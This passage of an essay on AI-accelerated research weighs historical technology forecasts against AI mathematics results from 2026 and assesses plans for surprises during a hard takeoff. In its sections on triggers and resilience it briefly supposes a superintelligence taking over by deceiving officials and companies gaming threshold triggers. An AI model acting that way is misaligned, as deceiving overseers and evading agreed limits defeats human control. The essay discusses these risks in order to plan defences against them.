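To tell these possibilities apart, outsiders would need to know how quickly improvements are getting harder to find. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts, saying it could help other developers move faster. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR saw no obvious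 bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks this brings full automation of AI research close, but notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Readers therefore can't check METR's conclusion about bottlenecks, which is the one that matters most for a hard takeoff.

Anthropic's own public estimate had been lower. In a document published in August, it said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the same document called it plausible that the company had already passed that factor. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the document's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR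 agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic's safety policy also has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Mowshowitz quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who read METR's report and the policy and concluded that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. Her conclusion is an interpretation of the policy and includes no new measurement of the speed of research.

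### What faster AI research shows about other technology

AI research is unusually easy for AI to speed up. Its experiments run on computers, many produce a score within hours, and the researchers are experts in using AI. Cunningham and colleagues warn that AI could improve rapidly at the narrow skills needed for AI research but much more slowly at other valuable work.

Data on public discoveries up to August 2026 show that the effect has been uneven. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found that the discovery of software vulnerabilities had accelerated sharply. Developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 vulnerabilities in 2025 and 39 in roughly the first seven months of 2026. Discovery in mathematics had probably sped up too, even before AI produced far larger results that autumn. But seven long-running efforts to make algorithms more efficient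 showed no clear acceleration. The chess program Stockfish, for example, has gained about 50 rating points a year from better software since 2013, with no sign of a recent change.

The lack of acceleration in algorithms is surprising, because an AI can check its own work there with very little effort. The METR note suggests that people may have spent much more on looking for vulnerabilities, or that AI companies may be keeping their best algorithms secret. If they are, public records will understate how fast the technology is advancing, and outsiders will have less warning.

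Discovery also outpaces use. The METR note cites figures from the security company VulnCheck showing that the number of newly reported vulnerabilities rose by 45% in the first half of 2026, while the number that attackers were known to have exploited rose by only 10%. Some of the difference may be due to delay, since attackers often exploit a flaw months or years after its discovery.

Outside computing, the evidence up to mid-2026 is weaker still. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand 2026), a study of open-access research papers, found that the number of papers had grown fastest in AI itself. Papers did not seem to contain more results than before, and theorems did not contain fewer errors. Authors were producing more, mostly because they were working in larger teams. These findings are little evidence of what AI could do after parity, since hardly any of the papers came from AI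 working alone.

Doubling the pace of AI research could still matter for every other field, because it brings parity closer. It would not shorten clinical trials or add laboratories, and we cannot infer λ in chemistry or engineering from it. I think the forecast of a century of progress in a decade is most credible for software, mathematics and the design of molecules on a computer. For technology as a whole, the forecast is plausible but unproven, and depends heavily on how quickly robots and equipment can multiply. The earliest unforeseen powers are therefore likely to be ones that an AI can develop and test on a computer, such as a new way of breaking into other computers, and they could arrive before hospitals and power stations have changed much.

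## How often new technological powers have taken experts by surprise

The number of surprises that faster invention would bring depends partly on how well people foresee inventions at the ordinary pace. In *The Precipice*, Ord imagines asking the leading scientists of 1930 to list the existential risks of the next hundred years. He thinks they would have missed most of the dangers in his book. Nuclear fission was unknown, genetic engineering was at least thirty years away, nobody had built an electronic computer, and few scientists believed that burning coal would warm the planet.

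Most of these omissions belong at grade two, because somebody had already described the danger without knowing what form it would take. In 1904 the chemist Frederick Soddy told British army engineers that anyone who could release the energy in atoms would have a weapon that could destroy the Earth. Wells's atomic bombs and Butler's machines were in print. In 1896 the chemist Svante Arrhenius had calculated how much extra carbon dioxide would warm the climate. A 1925 treaty banned germ weapons, though nobody yet knew how to redesign a germ. The scientists of 1930 could have found most of Ord's dangers in a library, along with many far-fetched ideas that came to nothing.

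A list of the dangers experts expected would also have included false alarms. In the 1930s, governments expected bombers to drop poison gas on cities. Britain handed out tens of millions of gas masks, but German bombers never dropped gas on the country during the Second World War.

Nuclear winter, like the damage from Midgley's refrigerants, was an unforeseen effect of something people had already built. In 1982 Paul Crutzen and John Birks were studying how a nuclear war would change the chemistry of the atmosphere when they realised how much sunlight the smoke from fires could block. Some of the scientists who calculated the resulting cold a year later had studied a 1971 dust storm that cooled the surface of Mars, research that weapons designers had no particular reason to follow.

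The designers also underestimated the power of a bomb they tested at Bikini Atoll in 1954. It released the energy of 15 million tons of TNT instead of the expected 6 million, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would play almost no part in the explosion.

### Fission, 1933 to 1945

Rutherford had good evidence when he dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" in September 1933. The year before, two physicists at his laboratory had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released far more energy than the proton carried, but so few protons hit a nucleus that the experiment used much more energy than it produced.

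In reply, Szilard thought of a chain reaction that used a different particle, the neutron, which James Chadwick had discovered in 1932. Nuclei do not repel neutrons, because neutrons have no electric charge. If some element gave off two neutrons each time it absorbed one, the number of neutrons could double at every step. After 80 doublings there would be about 10²⁴ neutrons (2⁸⁰), roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. At a hundred-millionth of a second per step, the 80 doublings would take less than a millionth of a second.

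Szilard applied for a patent in 1934 and later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. But he did not know which element would sustain a reaction. He suspected beryllium and later tested indium, but neither would work. In December 1938 he told the Admiralty that the patent was no longer worth keeping.

By then Fermi's group had split uranium without knowing it. In 1934 the chemist Ida Noddack suggested in print that the uranium in Fermi's experiments might have broken into several large pieces. Physicists ignored her because every nuclear reaction they knew of removed only small fragments from the nucleus. For them, fission was close to grade four, because an expert had described the process and they did not expect it to happen.

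In the same month that Szilard gave up on his patent, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found barium in their irradiated uranium. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained the result over Christmas by treating the nucleus as a drop of liquid that a small disturbance could split in two. They calculated that each split released about 200 million electronvolts, while burning a carbon atom releases about four electronvolts. By March 1939, teams in Paris and New York had shown that fission also releases the extra neutrons that Szilard needed.

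Experts still disagreed about whether anyone could make a bomb in time for the war. Niels Bohr worked out that fission by slow neutrons happened mainly in uranium-235, which makes up less than 1% of natural uranium, and thought that separating enough of it would take the industrial effort of a whole country. In 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls estimated that about half a kilogram might be enough. The Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, but their low estimate helped persuade the British government to take the idea seriously. Even in August 1945, some of the German physicists whom the British had interned at first refused to believe the news from Hiroshima. They had worked on uranium throughout the war and knew that a bomb was possible in principle, but they hadn't expected one so soon.

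In less than twelve years, leading physicists were surprised that useful nuclear energy was possible, then by how it worked, and then by when it arrived. Those who understood the discovery in 1939 had six and a half years of warning before the first nuclear test.

### Powers that people described in advance

Other technologies arrived decades after somebody had described them. Tsiolkovsky's space rockets and Clarke's communications satellites are the usual examples, though both were only partly foreseen. Clarke expected crews to live aboard his satellites because the valves in 1945 radio equipment burned out and needed replacing. The transistor, which physicists at Bell Labs built two years later, helped make the crews unnecessary. Sound calculations also didn't convince everyone. In January 1956, the year before the first satellite was launched, Britain's Astronomer Royal, Richard Woolley,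 called space travel "utter bilge", partly because he doubted that anyone would pay for it.

In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), Clarke later sorted inventions by whether people had expected them. His expected column includes flying machines, submarines, telephones and spaceships, while the unexpected one includes X-rays, photography, sound recording and nuclear energy. The expected column also includes immortality, invisibility and telepathy, which people had wanted for centuries. This suggests that many successful "predictions" of technology began as wishes. Listing nuclear energy as unexpected is debatable, because Soddy and Wells had written about it beforehand, and it shows how much the count depends on what qualifies as a prediction.

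The same difficulty arises with more recent inventions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists roughly thirty technologies that appeared or spread in the century after 1925. Many had an earlier advocate. Christian Hülsmeyer patented a way to detect ships with radio waves in 1904, Ludwig Haberlandt proposed hormonal contraception around 1920, and Charles Babbage designed a general-purpose computer in the 1830s. DNA fingerprinting is a better candidate for grade three, because in 1925 nobody knew that DNA carried heredity. But historians searching for forerunners already know what to look for, and with enough novels and patents they will find one for almost anything, even if no planner at the time could have picked it out.

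### What studies of forecasts have measured

A fairer test is to grade every forecast on a list written in advance. The best-known list is in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a research organisation. It names 100 technical innovations as "very likely" before the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts grade each one on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What were they thinking?" and averaged their grades.

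*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser 2016) reports that about 45 of the 100 forecasts counted as accurate. The experts rated four forecasts highest: cheap worldwide communication, business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to homes, and a range of uses for lasers. All four were grade-one forecasts because they extended technology that already existed in 1967. The lowest ratings went to human hibernation for short and long periods, nuclear explosives for mining and other peaceful purposes, and cheap missile defence.

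Kahn and Wiener had been much more confident, writing that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates. They also gave a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, with odds between 1:5 and 5:1, or probabilities of 17% to 83%. Muehlhauser reasons that they must have given each item on the main list a probability above 83%. On that reading, they should have expected more than 83 successes, and they got about 45. The reading is uncertain, because Kahn and Wiener also deny in the book that they are trying to predict the future. And without a poll of other experts from 1967, we can't tell whether 45 was a good score.

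The errors differed by field. Albright found that forecasts about computers and communication were about 80% correct, a much higher share than in other fields. The economist John Kay wrote in *The future is not what it used to be* (1998) that someone in 1966 who projected past progress in materials, transport and drugs would have expected far more than happened, and would have underestimated progress only in electronics. Some technologies failed to spread for reasons unrelated to engineering. Kay wrote that automated grocery stores were feasible by 1998 but that people did not want them.

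Older forecasts did no better. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions by Americans with what later happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. General technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and expertise in the particular field was unrelated. Predictions about the effects of a technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. In Holden Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems … Fine* (2022), graders judged that a little under half of the clear predictions by Clarke and Isaac Asimov had come true, and about a third of Robert Heinlein's.

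The scores are similar partly because the researchers chose famous forecasters, and partly because graders can be generous with vague wording. A more serious limitation is that the scores measure the share of predictions that came true, not the share of important inventions that somebody had predicted. If 45 of 100 forecasts come true, the score is 45% whether the period produced 60 important inventions, of which the forecasters predicted three-quarters, or 450, of which they predicted a tenth. Nobody has a complete list of important inventions, so these studies can't show how common grade-three surprises are.

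### The mathematics of autumn 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 major open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow noted in *Open No More* (2026) that these were under 10% of the problems the company had given its AI. More results followed from OpenAI and Anthropic. Together, the results are a useful test of whether a stronger mind would surprise experts, because many of them had published their expectations beforehand.

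#### Surprised by the date

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed a hypothesis that, if true, would give a very precise estimate of how many prime numbers there are up to a given size. Most mathematicians believed it, but *Why no one is trying to solve math's greatest mystery* (Howlett, 2026), published in *Scientific American* in May 2026, describes how few of them were working on a proof. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the expected date of a proof on the forecasting site Metaculus was in the 2040s as late as July, and around 2035 just before a proof was announced in November. Forecasters probably expected one somewhat earlier than those dates, because many rarely update their entries. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude.

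The method was a surprise too. The proof develops an argument Sergei Stepanov used for a simpler, analogous problem, but one ingredient of that argument is hard to reproduce for whole numbers. Alpöge combined two ideas from a toy version of the problem, and Claude then found how to make them work in the real problem. According to the timeline in Alpöge's letter, this last stage took about six weeks, from 6 October, when OpenAI announced one of the ingredients, to 16 November.

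The proof of the Riemann hypothesis brought no new practical power. It changes "nothing at all" for cryptography, which relies heavily on prime numbers, according to Key Material's *The Riemann hypothesis and cryptography* (2026). One general reason is that anyone who wanted to use the hypothesis could already write a program that assumed it was true and see whether the program worked.

#### Surprised by the answer

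The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The standard method takes about n² steps, and for decades nobody could lower the exponent. Nor could anyone lower it for all-pairs shortest paths (APSP), the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points in a network, which takes about n³ steps. The computer scientist Bill Gasarch wrote in 2024 that experts widely believed both exponents to be the best possible. One of his reasons was that many attempts to beat them had failed, though he noted that this was not mathematical evidence. A 2026 post on Computational Complexity, the blog he shares with Fortnow, reprinted this text alongside the news that both beliefs were false (*3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!*).

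Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, explain the refutation, which Claude discovered.

1. Researchers had already shown how to turn both problems into one about finding triangles in a network with relatively few links. They had meant this as evidence that the triangle problem was hard.
2. The triangle problem amounts to multiplying two long, thin tables of numbers and keeping only some of the entries in the answer.
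3. Claude modified a multiplication method from 1982 so that it skips the steps that matter only for unwanted entries.
4. The earlier translations then carried the saving back to 3SUM, APSP and many other problems at once.

Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other multiplication formulas and failed. The experts were wrong about the answer even though they had most of the ideas they needed and were trying roughly the right approach. The result also shows that one unexpected advance can have many immediate consequences if people have already worked out how a set of problems are connected.

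The exponents fell from 2 to 1.9992 and from 3 to 2.9995, changes too small to notice when planning a route. For a list of a billion numbers, the first change reduces the number of steps by a factor of (10⁹)^0.0008, or about 1.017, before allowing for the extra work in the new method. Halving the number of steps would take a list of about 10³⁷⁶ numbers, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the visible universe.

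Later the same month, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the time needed to solve a standard logic puzzle called 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. The company found an algorithm whose running time grows slightly more slowly than exponentially. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) points out that the algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of a set of cities. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the programs engineers already use for such puzzles.

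#### Surprised by the method

The Unique Games Conjecture concerns a puzzle in which many constraints must hold at once. It implies that, unless P equals NP, no efficient algorithm can improve even slightly on the standard approximation for a large class of optimisation problems. Experts disagreed about whether it was true. When Dor Minzer, a leading specialist, received a message in September hinting that a proof was coming, he first thought it was a joke, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026).

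Dana Moshkovitz had worked on the conjecture for many years and never doubted it, but she did not recognise OpenAI's way of proving it. In messages that her husband published in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), she called the central construction "a completely new bizarre code" and wrote that nobody could read the paper without help from AI. A computer had already checked the proof by then, so experts had good reason to accept a result they could not yet follow.

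This is an example of strong uncontainability because experts had the blueprint and could not see why it worked. The example is only partial because they could hope to learn why, and they had a checker that did not depend on their understanding. Someone inspecting an AI's plan for a factory or an election campaign would have no such checker.

The proof shows that certain improvements are practically unattainable. It does not make any computer program faster, so it is more like Lloyd's physical limits than a new technology.

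#### An outcome missing from the list

Matrix multiplication, a basic operation in scientific computing and AI, is a small example of unawareness. In August 2026 the best known method for tables with n rows took about n^2.37117 steps. In October OpenAI lowered the exponent to 2.25. Gasarch then thought that either someone would lower it again, or there would be no progress for a while and he would start to suspect that 2.25 was the best possible. In November OpenAI proved that no method using only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division can do better. "It never occurred to me that 2.25 would be *proven optimal*," he wrote in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026). The proof technically fell under his second outcome, but only because that outcome covered every case without further progress.

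#### Whether the lack of practical use is reassuring

These results surprised experts a great deal, but by early December 2026 none had given anyone an important new practical power. The most practical effect of AI research that year was a rush of newly found software flaws, and security experts had long expected something of that kind. A surprising discovery is not necessarily a powerful one, so counting surprises in mathematics would overstate how many unforeseen powers to expect.

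A few weeks is too short to settle the matter, though. In 1940 the mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote that nobody had found a warlike use for number theory or relativity, or seemed likely to for many years. Military and commercial codes have relied on number theory since the 1970s. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks the methods matter more than the theorems. He expects whatever proved the Riemann hypothesis to work on anything people can reliably test, including improvements to AI. This is plausible for software but less clear for drugs or machines, where each test takes time and materials.

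### Forecasts of AI's own progress

The people closest to this work did not foresee its timing. In 2022 Fortnow wrote that AI was a long way from filling in the details of his informal proofs. He later admitted in Computational Complexity that he had "failed to imagine" AI finding the proofs itself within five years. In *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations*, Gasarch (2026) reports that he and Fortnow agreed on 1 September 2026 that an AI might not solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, for a while. OpenAI announced a solution to one of them a week later.

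Gasarch's guesses about when the Unique Games Conjecture would be proved included errors in both directions. In 2006 he expected a proof by 2011, which was too early. In 2016 he expected one by 2026, which was right. Gasarch (2026) recalls in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* that in January 2026 he thought a proof would take another 10 to 20 years, which was too late.

Forecasting tournaments have found a similar lag. In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best AI score on MATH, a set of competition problems. The forecasters expected about 13% by the middle of 2022, but the actual score was about 50%. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and AI specialists 8.6%, that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from OpenAI and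 Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

Other predictions expected progress far too soon. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon expected a computer to become world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five or ten years, but demand for radiologists kept growing. These cases are too few to prove a pattern, but recent forecasts seem to have underestimated AI's progress mainly on tasks with a clear score, and to have overestimated how soon it would do whole jobs.

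People may also overreact to a surprise. Mowshowitz reports that within about a week of the Riemann proof, the odds on one prediction market that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%. He called the jump an overreaction, though he thought the odds should already have been above 5%.

Nearly all of these errors are at grade one. Forecasters could name the capability, and often the exact test, and were wrong only about the timing. Timing errors matter because a hard takeoff is by definition a question of speed, but they give little evidence of how often AI will produce something that nobody has named.

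### Estimating what nobody has seen

Statisticians can estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind as N₁/N, where N is the number of observations so far and N₁ is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once. I. J. Good, who later described the intelligence explosion, published this method in 1953 and credited the basic idea to Turing.

Suppose a laboratory has logged 40 accidents: 14 spills, 10 burns, 6 electric shocks, 3 gas leaks, 2 falls, and 5 accidents of different kinds that each happened once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next accident will be of a kind not yet in the log is 5/40, or about 12.5%.

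We can see why this works by removing each of the 40 accidents in turn and checking whether the other 39 include one of the same kind. The five one-off accidents have no match, so each would have surprised someone who knew only about the other 39. That makes 5 out of 40 a fair guess for the chance that the next accident will be a surprise. The method is attractive for estimating grade-three surprises because nobody has to describe the kinds of accident missing from the record.

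The method is much harder to apply to inventions, because the answer depends on what counts as a kind. If every invention is its own kind, N₁ equals N, and the estimated chance that the next invention will be of a new kind is 100%. If the only kinds are physics, biology and computing, each has appeared many times and the estimate is zero. The method also counts a trivial new kind the same as a dangerous one, so it can't replace a judgement about how dangerous the unknown is, such as Ord's.

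The estimate also assumes that the next observation comes from the same process as the earlier ones. Suppose the laboratory starts working with live viruses, which soon account for 80% of its accidents, and half of those are of kinds not in the log. The chance that the next accident is of a new kind is then 0.2 × 12.5% + 0.8 × 50%, or 42.5%. No one could have estimated the 50% from the old log, which gives only the 12.5%.

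Something like this happened with 3SUM in October 2026. Experts had reasonably taken decades of failed attempts to find a faster method as a sign that none existed. But people had made all those attempts, so the failures were good evidence of what the next human attempt would find and weaker evidence about a new kind of researcher that could try many more combinations of known methods. A hard takeoff would change the research process again, and probably by more.

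AI would also increase the amount of searching. Extensions of the Good–Turing method can estimate how many new kinds another 40 accidents would reveal, but they become unreliable when the new sample is much larger than the old one. If AI makes far more discoveries in a few years than people have made in all of history, the historical record will be too small a sample to estimate how many of them will be of a new kind, even if AI searches the same way people do.

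## Plans that could work against effects nobody has foreseen

If the record of past inventions can't show how many surprises a hard takeoff would bring, plans for dealing with them have to work without that knowledge. Every plan can be tested by asking whether it would help against a capability nobody has foreseen. A stockpile of smallpox vaccine probably would not help, because it protects only against smallpox and a few closely related viruses. Spare generators in hospitals might, because patients need electricity whatever caused the outage.

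### The Collingridge dilemma

While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. This problem is now called the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy who described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980).

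Midgley's refrigerants are a good example. In 1930 his employers could easily have chosen a different chemical, but they knew of no reason to. By 1974, when Molina and Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons could destroy ozone, refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans all over the world used them. In 1987 governments agreed to cut production, but atmospheric scientists don't expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover until about the 2060s. Acting late was harder but still possible, because governments had 13 years between the warning and the treaty. In a hard takeoff, people might have only days between learning of a harm and losing the ability to do anything about it.

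Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem. He advised people to prefer decisions whose mistakes show up quickly and are easy to undo. A government that lets an AI system run its power grid, for example, could keep enough trained staff to run the grid by hand. This helps against an unforeseen fault as much as a foreseen one, but not if the first mistake is irreversible, or if competitors without such staff can undercut those who have them.

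### Plans that do tolerably in many futures

Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed a method for making decisions without reliable forecasts. They call a situation deeply uncertain when decision-makers don't know or can't agree on how actions lead to results, how likely each future is, or how to value the outcomes. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), they proposed looking for a robust plan, which performs acceptably across many futures, instead of the best plan for the most likely future.

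An analyst using the method starts with a proposed plan and tests it on a computer against hundreds or thousands of possible futures. The analyst then looks for conditions shared by the futures in which the plan fails, changes the plan to handle them, tests it again, and shows the decision-makers the trade-offs in each version. Lempert and David Groves did this for a water agency in southern California. The agency's plan did badly mainly in futures where the climate became drier and other sources of water also fell short, so the agency knew to watch for those conditions.

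A common way to compare plans is by regret, which is how much worse a plan does in a given future than the best available plan would have done. The scores below, invented for illustration, show the benefit of three ways to spend the same budget, from 0 to 100, with the regret in brackets.

| Plan | Quiet decade | New virus | Attack on power grid | Crop disease | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
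| Vaccine factories | 60 (20) | 90 (0) | 10 (50) | 10 (50) | 50 |
| Backup power, food stores and isolation wards | 50 (30) | 70 (20) | 60 (0) | 60 (0) | **30** |
| Reserve fund | 80 (0) | 30 (60) | 40 (20) | 50 (10) | 60 |

Backup supplies are the best plan in only two of the four futures, but they never fall more than 30 points behind the best plan. Someone who wants to keep the largest regret small should choose them, and doesn't need to know how likely each future is.

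Now suppose a fifth future arrives that nobody listed. Money is useful in it because officials can spend it on whatever the new problem requires, but vaccines and stored food help little. Vaccine factories score 20, backup supplies 0 and the reserve fund 90. Backup supplies then have a regret of 90, the highest in the table, and the reserve fund becomes the best choice because its largest regret, 60, is smaller than that of either other plan. If the surprise instead comes too quickly for anyone to spend the money, the scores might be 20, 70 and 10, in the same order, and backup supplies remain the best choice.

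The government can't write either of these columns beforehand. The method still guarantees that backup supplies will do tolerably in the four listed futures, but it can no longer guarantee that their regret will be at most 30, or even that they are the most robust plan. Adding a column called "something else" does not help unless somebody can fill it in.

Simulating more futures does not solve this either, because the computer varies only the quantities its programmers included. A model of rainfall, demand and prices can produce a million futures, but none in which a chemical contaminates the wells. In 2020, Orange County in California had to shut dozens of wells because of long-lasting industrial chemicals called PFAS. To cope with such a surprise, a plan needs a mechanism that works whatever the surprise is.

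### Better decisions and better decision-makers

Good judgement is one such mechanism, since somebody will have to decide what to do about any surprise. That would be harder if technology advanced ten times faster and people did not speed up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares this to living through the last century awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want AI tools that check claims and arguments, and rules that let officials use them. They noted that in 2025, civil servants doing sensitive work in the United States and Britain could not easily use the best publicly available models.

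Some evidence suggests that such tools can improve people's reasoning. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an experiment in which short conversations with the language model GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted for a couple of months. But the facts about those theories were already well documented, and a tool may have no settled facts to draw on about a capability that appeared last week. An AI that is good at correcting false beliefs may also be just as good at spreading them.

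The character of the people in charge also matters most when no rule covers the situation. During the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. According to the usual account, its captain thought war had begun and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, but another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), by the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, provides more systematic evidence. It examines national leaders who died in office from illness or accident, because the timing of those deaths was close to random. Economic growth changed noticeably after the deaths of autocrats but not after those of democratic leaders. Individuals evidently make a difference where few institutions constrain them, and whoever controls the first superintelligence could be in that position.

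Acting on this is hard because people disagree about who is responsible, and nobody has handled a takeoff before. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that machine-learning researchers form a "union of concerned computer scientists" and refuse to work for companies or governments that cross certain lines. They would have to do it soon, because they will lose most of their bargaining power once AI can do their jobs. The plan also depends on the researchers judging correctly whom to help. A mistake would give more power to the wrong people, though institutions that limit everyone's power offer some protection.

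### Agreed trigger points

If AI improves in small steps, there may never be a day when everyone agrees that something serious has begun. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest choosing a trigger in advance, such as the point at which AI does half the work of machine-learning researchers. Countries could also tie agreements to triggers, so that limits on claiming resources in space, for instance, take effect only when the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. Such agreements are easier to make while the trigger seems remote.

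Stock exchanges have shown that a trigger can work without anyone foreseeing the cause. After the crash of October 1987, American exchanges introduced a rule that halts trading when prices fall too far. By 2020, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 index stopped trading for 15 minutes. This happened four times in March 2020 because of the pandemic. The people who wrote the rule did not have to imagine a pandemic, because the rule applies to any large fall in prices, whatever the cause.

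Triggers can also go wrong. China introduced a similar rule in January 2016 and suspended it within days, after investors apparently rushed to sell before trading stopped. AI companies that expected a trigger to bring restrictions might hurry to finish their work first, or describe it so that it seemed to fall below the threshold. Triggers also miss any surprise that doesn't change what they measure. One based on how much research AI does would miss a single dangerous discovery by a system well below the threshold.

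### Resilience

Resilience means keeping essential services going, or restoring them quickly, after something has damaged them. It is easier to plan than most defences because people can list what they need without knowing what might take it away. They need air, water, food, warmth and a way to communicate, as they did in 1890.

If a government in 1975 had stored a year's food in case a huge volcanic eruption dimmed the Sun, it would also have been partly prepared for nuclear winter, which nobody described until several years later, because both dangers reduce harvests in the same way.

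Resilience works better against accidents than against opponents, because a hostile group or AI would deliberately target the warehouses. It could also attack in a way that stored food does nothing to prevent, such as by deceiving the officials who control the food. Against a superintelligence determined to take over, food stores and spare generators would probably achieve little. They are more useful if people get new weapons from an AI that is good at research but isn't trying to take over, or if a new technology causes harm that nobody intended.

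### Defensive technology first

If people can't stop a dangerous invention, they may still be able to develop a protective one first. Bostrom calls this differential technological development. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend far-UVC lamps, protective equipment and systems for detecting new germs. Far-UVC is ultraviolet light with a wavelength of about 222 nanometres. It damages microbes in the air, including ones nobody has identified, but barely penetrates human skin. In a 2022 experiment, British and American researchers released bacteria into a room-sized chamber, and the lamps reduced the number in the air by about 98% within five minutes. This is promising, but a trial showing that fewer people fall ill would be stronger evidence.

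The lamps would help against an airborne germ that nobody has imagined, but not against a poison in food or a flaw in software. Every defence covers a limited range of dangers, which somebody has to choose in advance. Some research helps attackers as well as defenders. A defensive product can also have unforeseen effects of its own, as the safe refrigerants did, so it needs testing while it is still easy to withdraw.

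### Reserves kept for later

Money saved for an emergency can go to whatever the emergency turns out to be. Suppose there are 100 possible dangers and only one will arrive. A defence against each costs $1 billion if built in advance, or $3 billion if built in a hurry. Preparing for all 100 costs $100 billion, while waiting to see which one arrives costs $3 billion. Waiting is also the only way to pay for a defence against a danger nobody listed. But waiting works only if $3 billion can buy the defence in time.

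A useful reserve for dealing with unforeseen effects includes skilled people, spare laboratories and factories that can switch products, as well as cash. The COVID-19 vaccines show why. The American company Moderna designed its vaccine within days of the publication of the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and regulators authorised it that December. Governments spent billions of dollars to speed this up, and the spending worked because scientists had already spent years studying related viruses and learning to make vaccines from messenger RNA.

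Reserves tend to shrink between emergencies. The United States distributed about 85 million respirator masks from its national stockpile during the 2009 flu pandemic and had not replaced most of them when COVID-19 arrived. The speed of a takeoff is a bigger problem. A fund could pay for several rounds of research during a takeoff that lasted ten years, but if the takeoff lasted a week, the money would not be spent in time.

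### Forecasts by AI

AI might reduce the number of surprises by forecasting better than people can, and its forecasting has improved quickly. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, which no AI had won before, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). A year earlier, Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with a company building such systems, had written that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he explains that he had changed his mind by August 2026, when a bot called laertes was leading with 661 points and the best human had 621.

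How well an AI forecasts depends on both the model and the software around it. In the spring 2026 Cup, a standard bot based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 came only 33rd, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes how the leading systems guide an ordinary model through a long research process, giving it tools and advice about when to delegate work to other copies of itself.

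Metaculus also runs a more controlled comparison between teams. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time, so the result is effectively a tie. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Individually, four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every bot. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points, which suggests that the choice of bots matters a great deal.

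These contests measure how well forecasters answer questions that somebody has already thought to ask. Each question has to name an event, a deadline and a way to settle the answer. In 1890, the organisers of a contest could have asked whether surgeons would use a safer anaesthetic by 1900, but not whether they would use X-rays, which had not yet been discovered. A perfect score would show great skill at grades one and two, but the contest would not have tested grade three.

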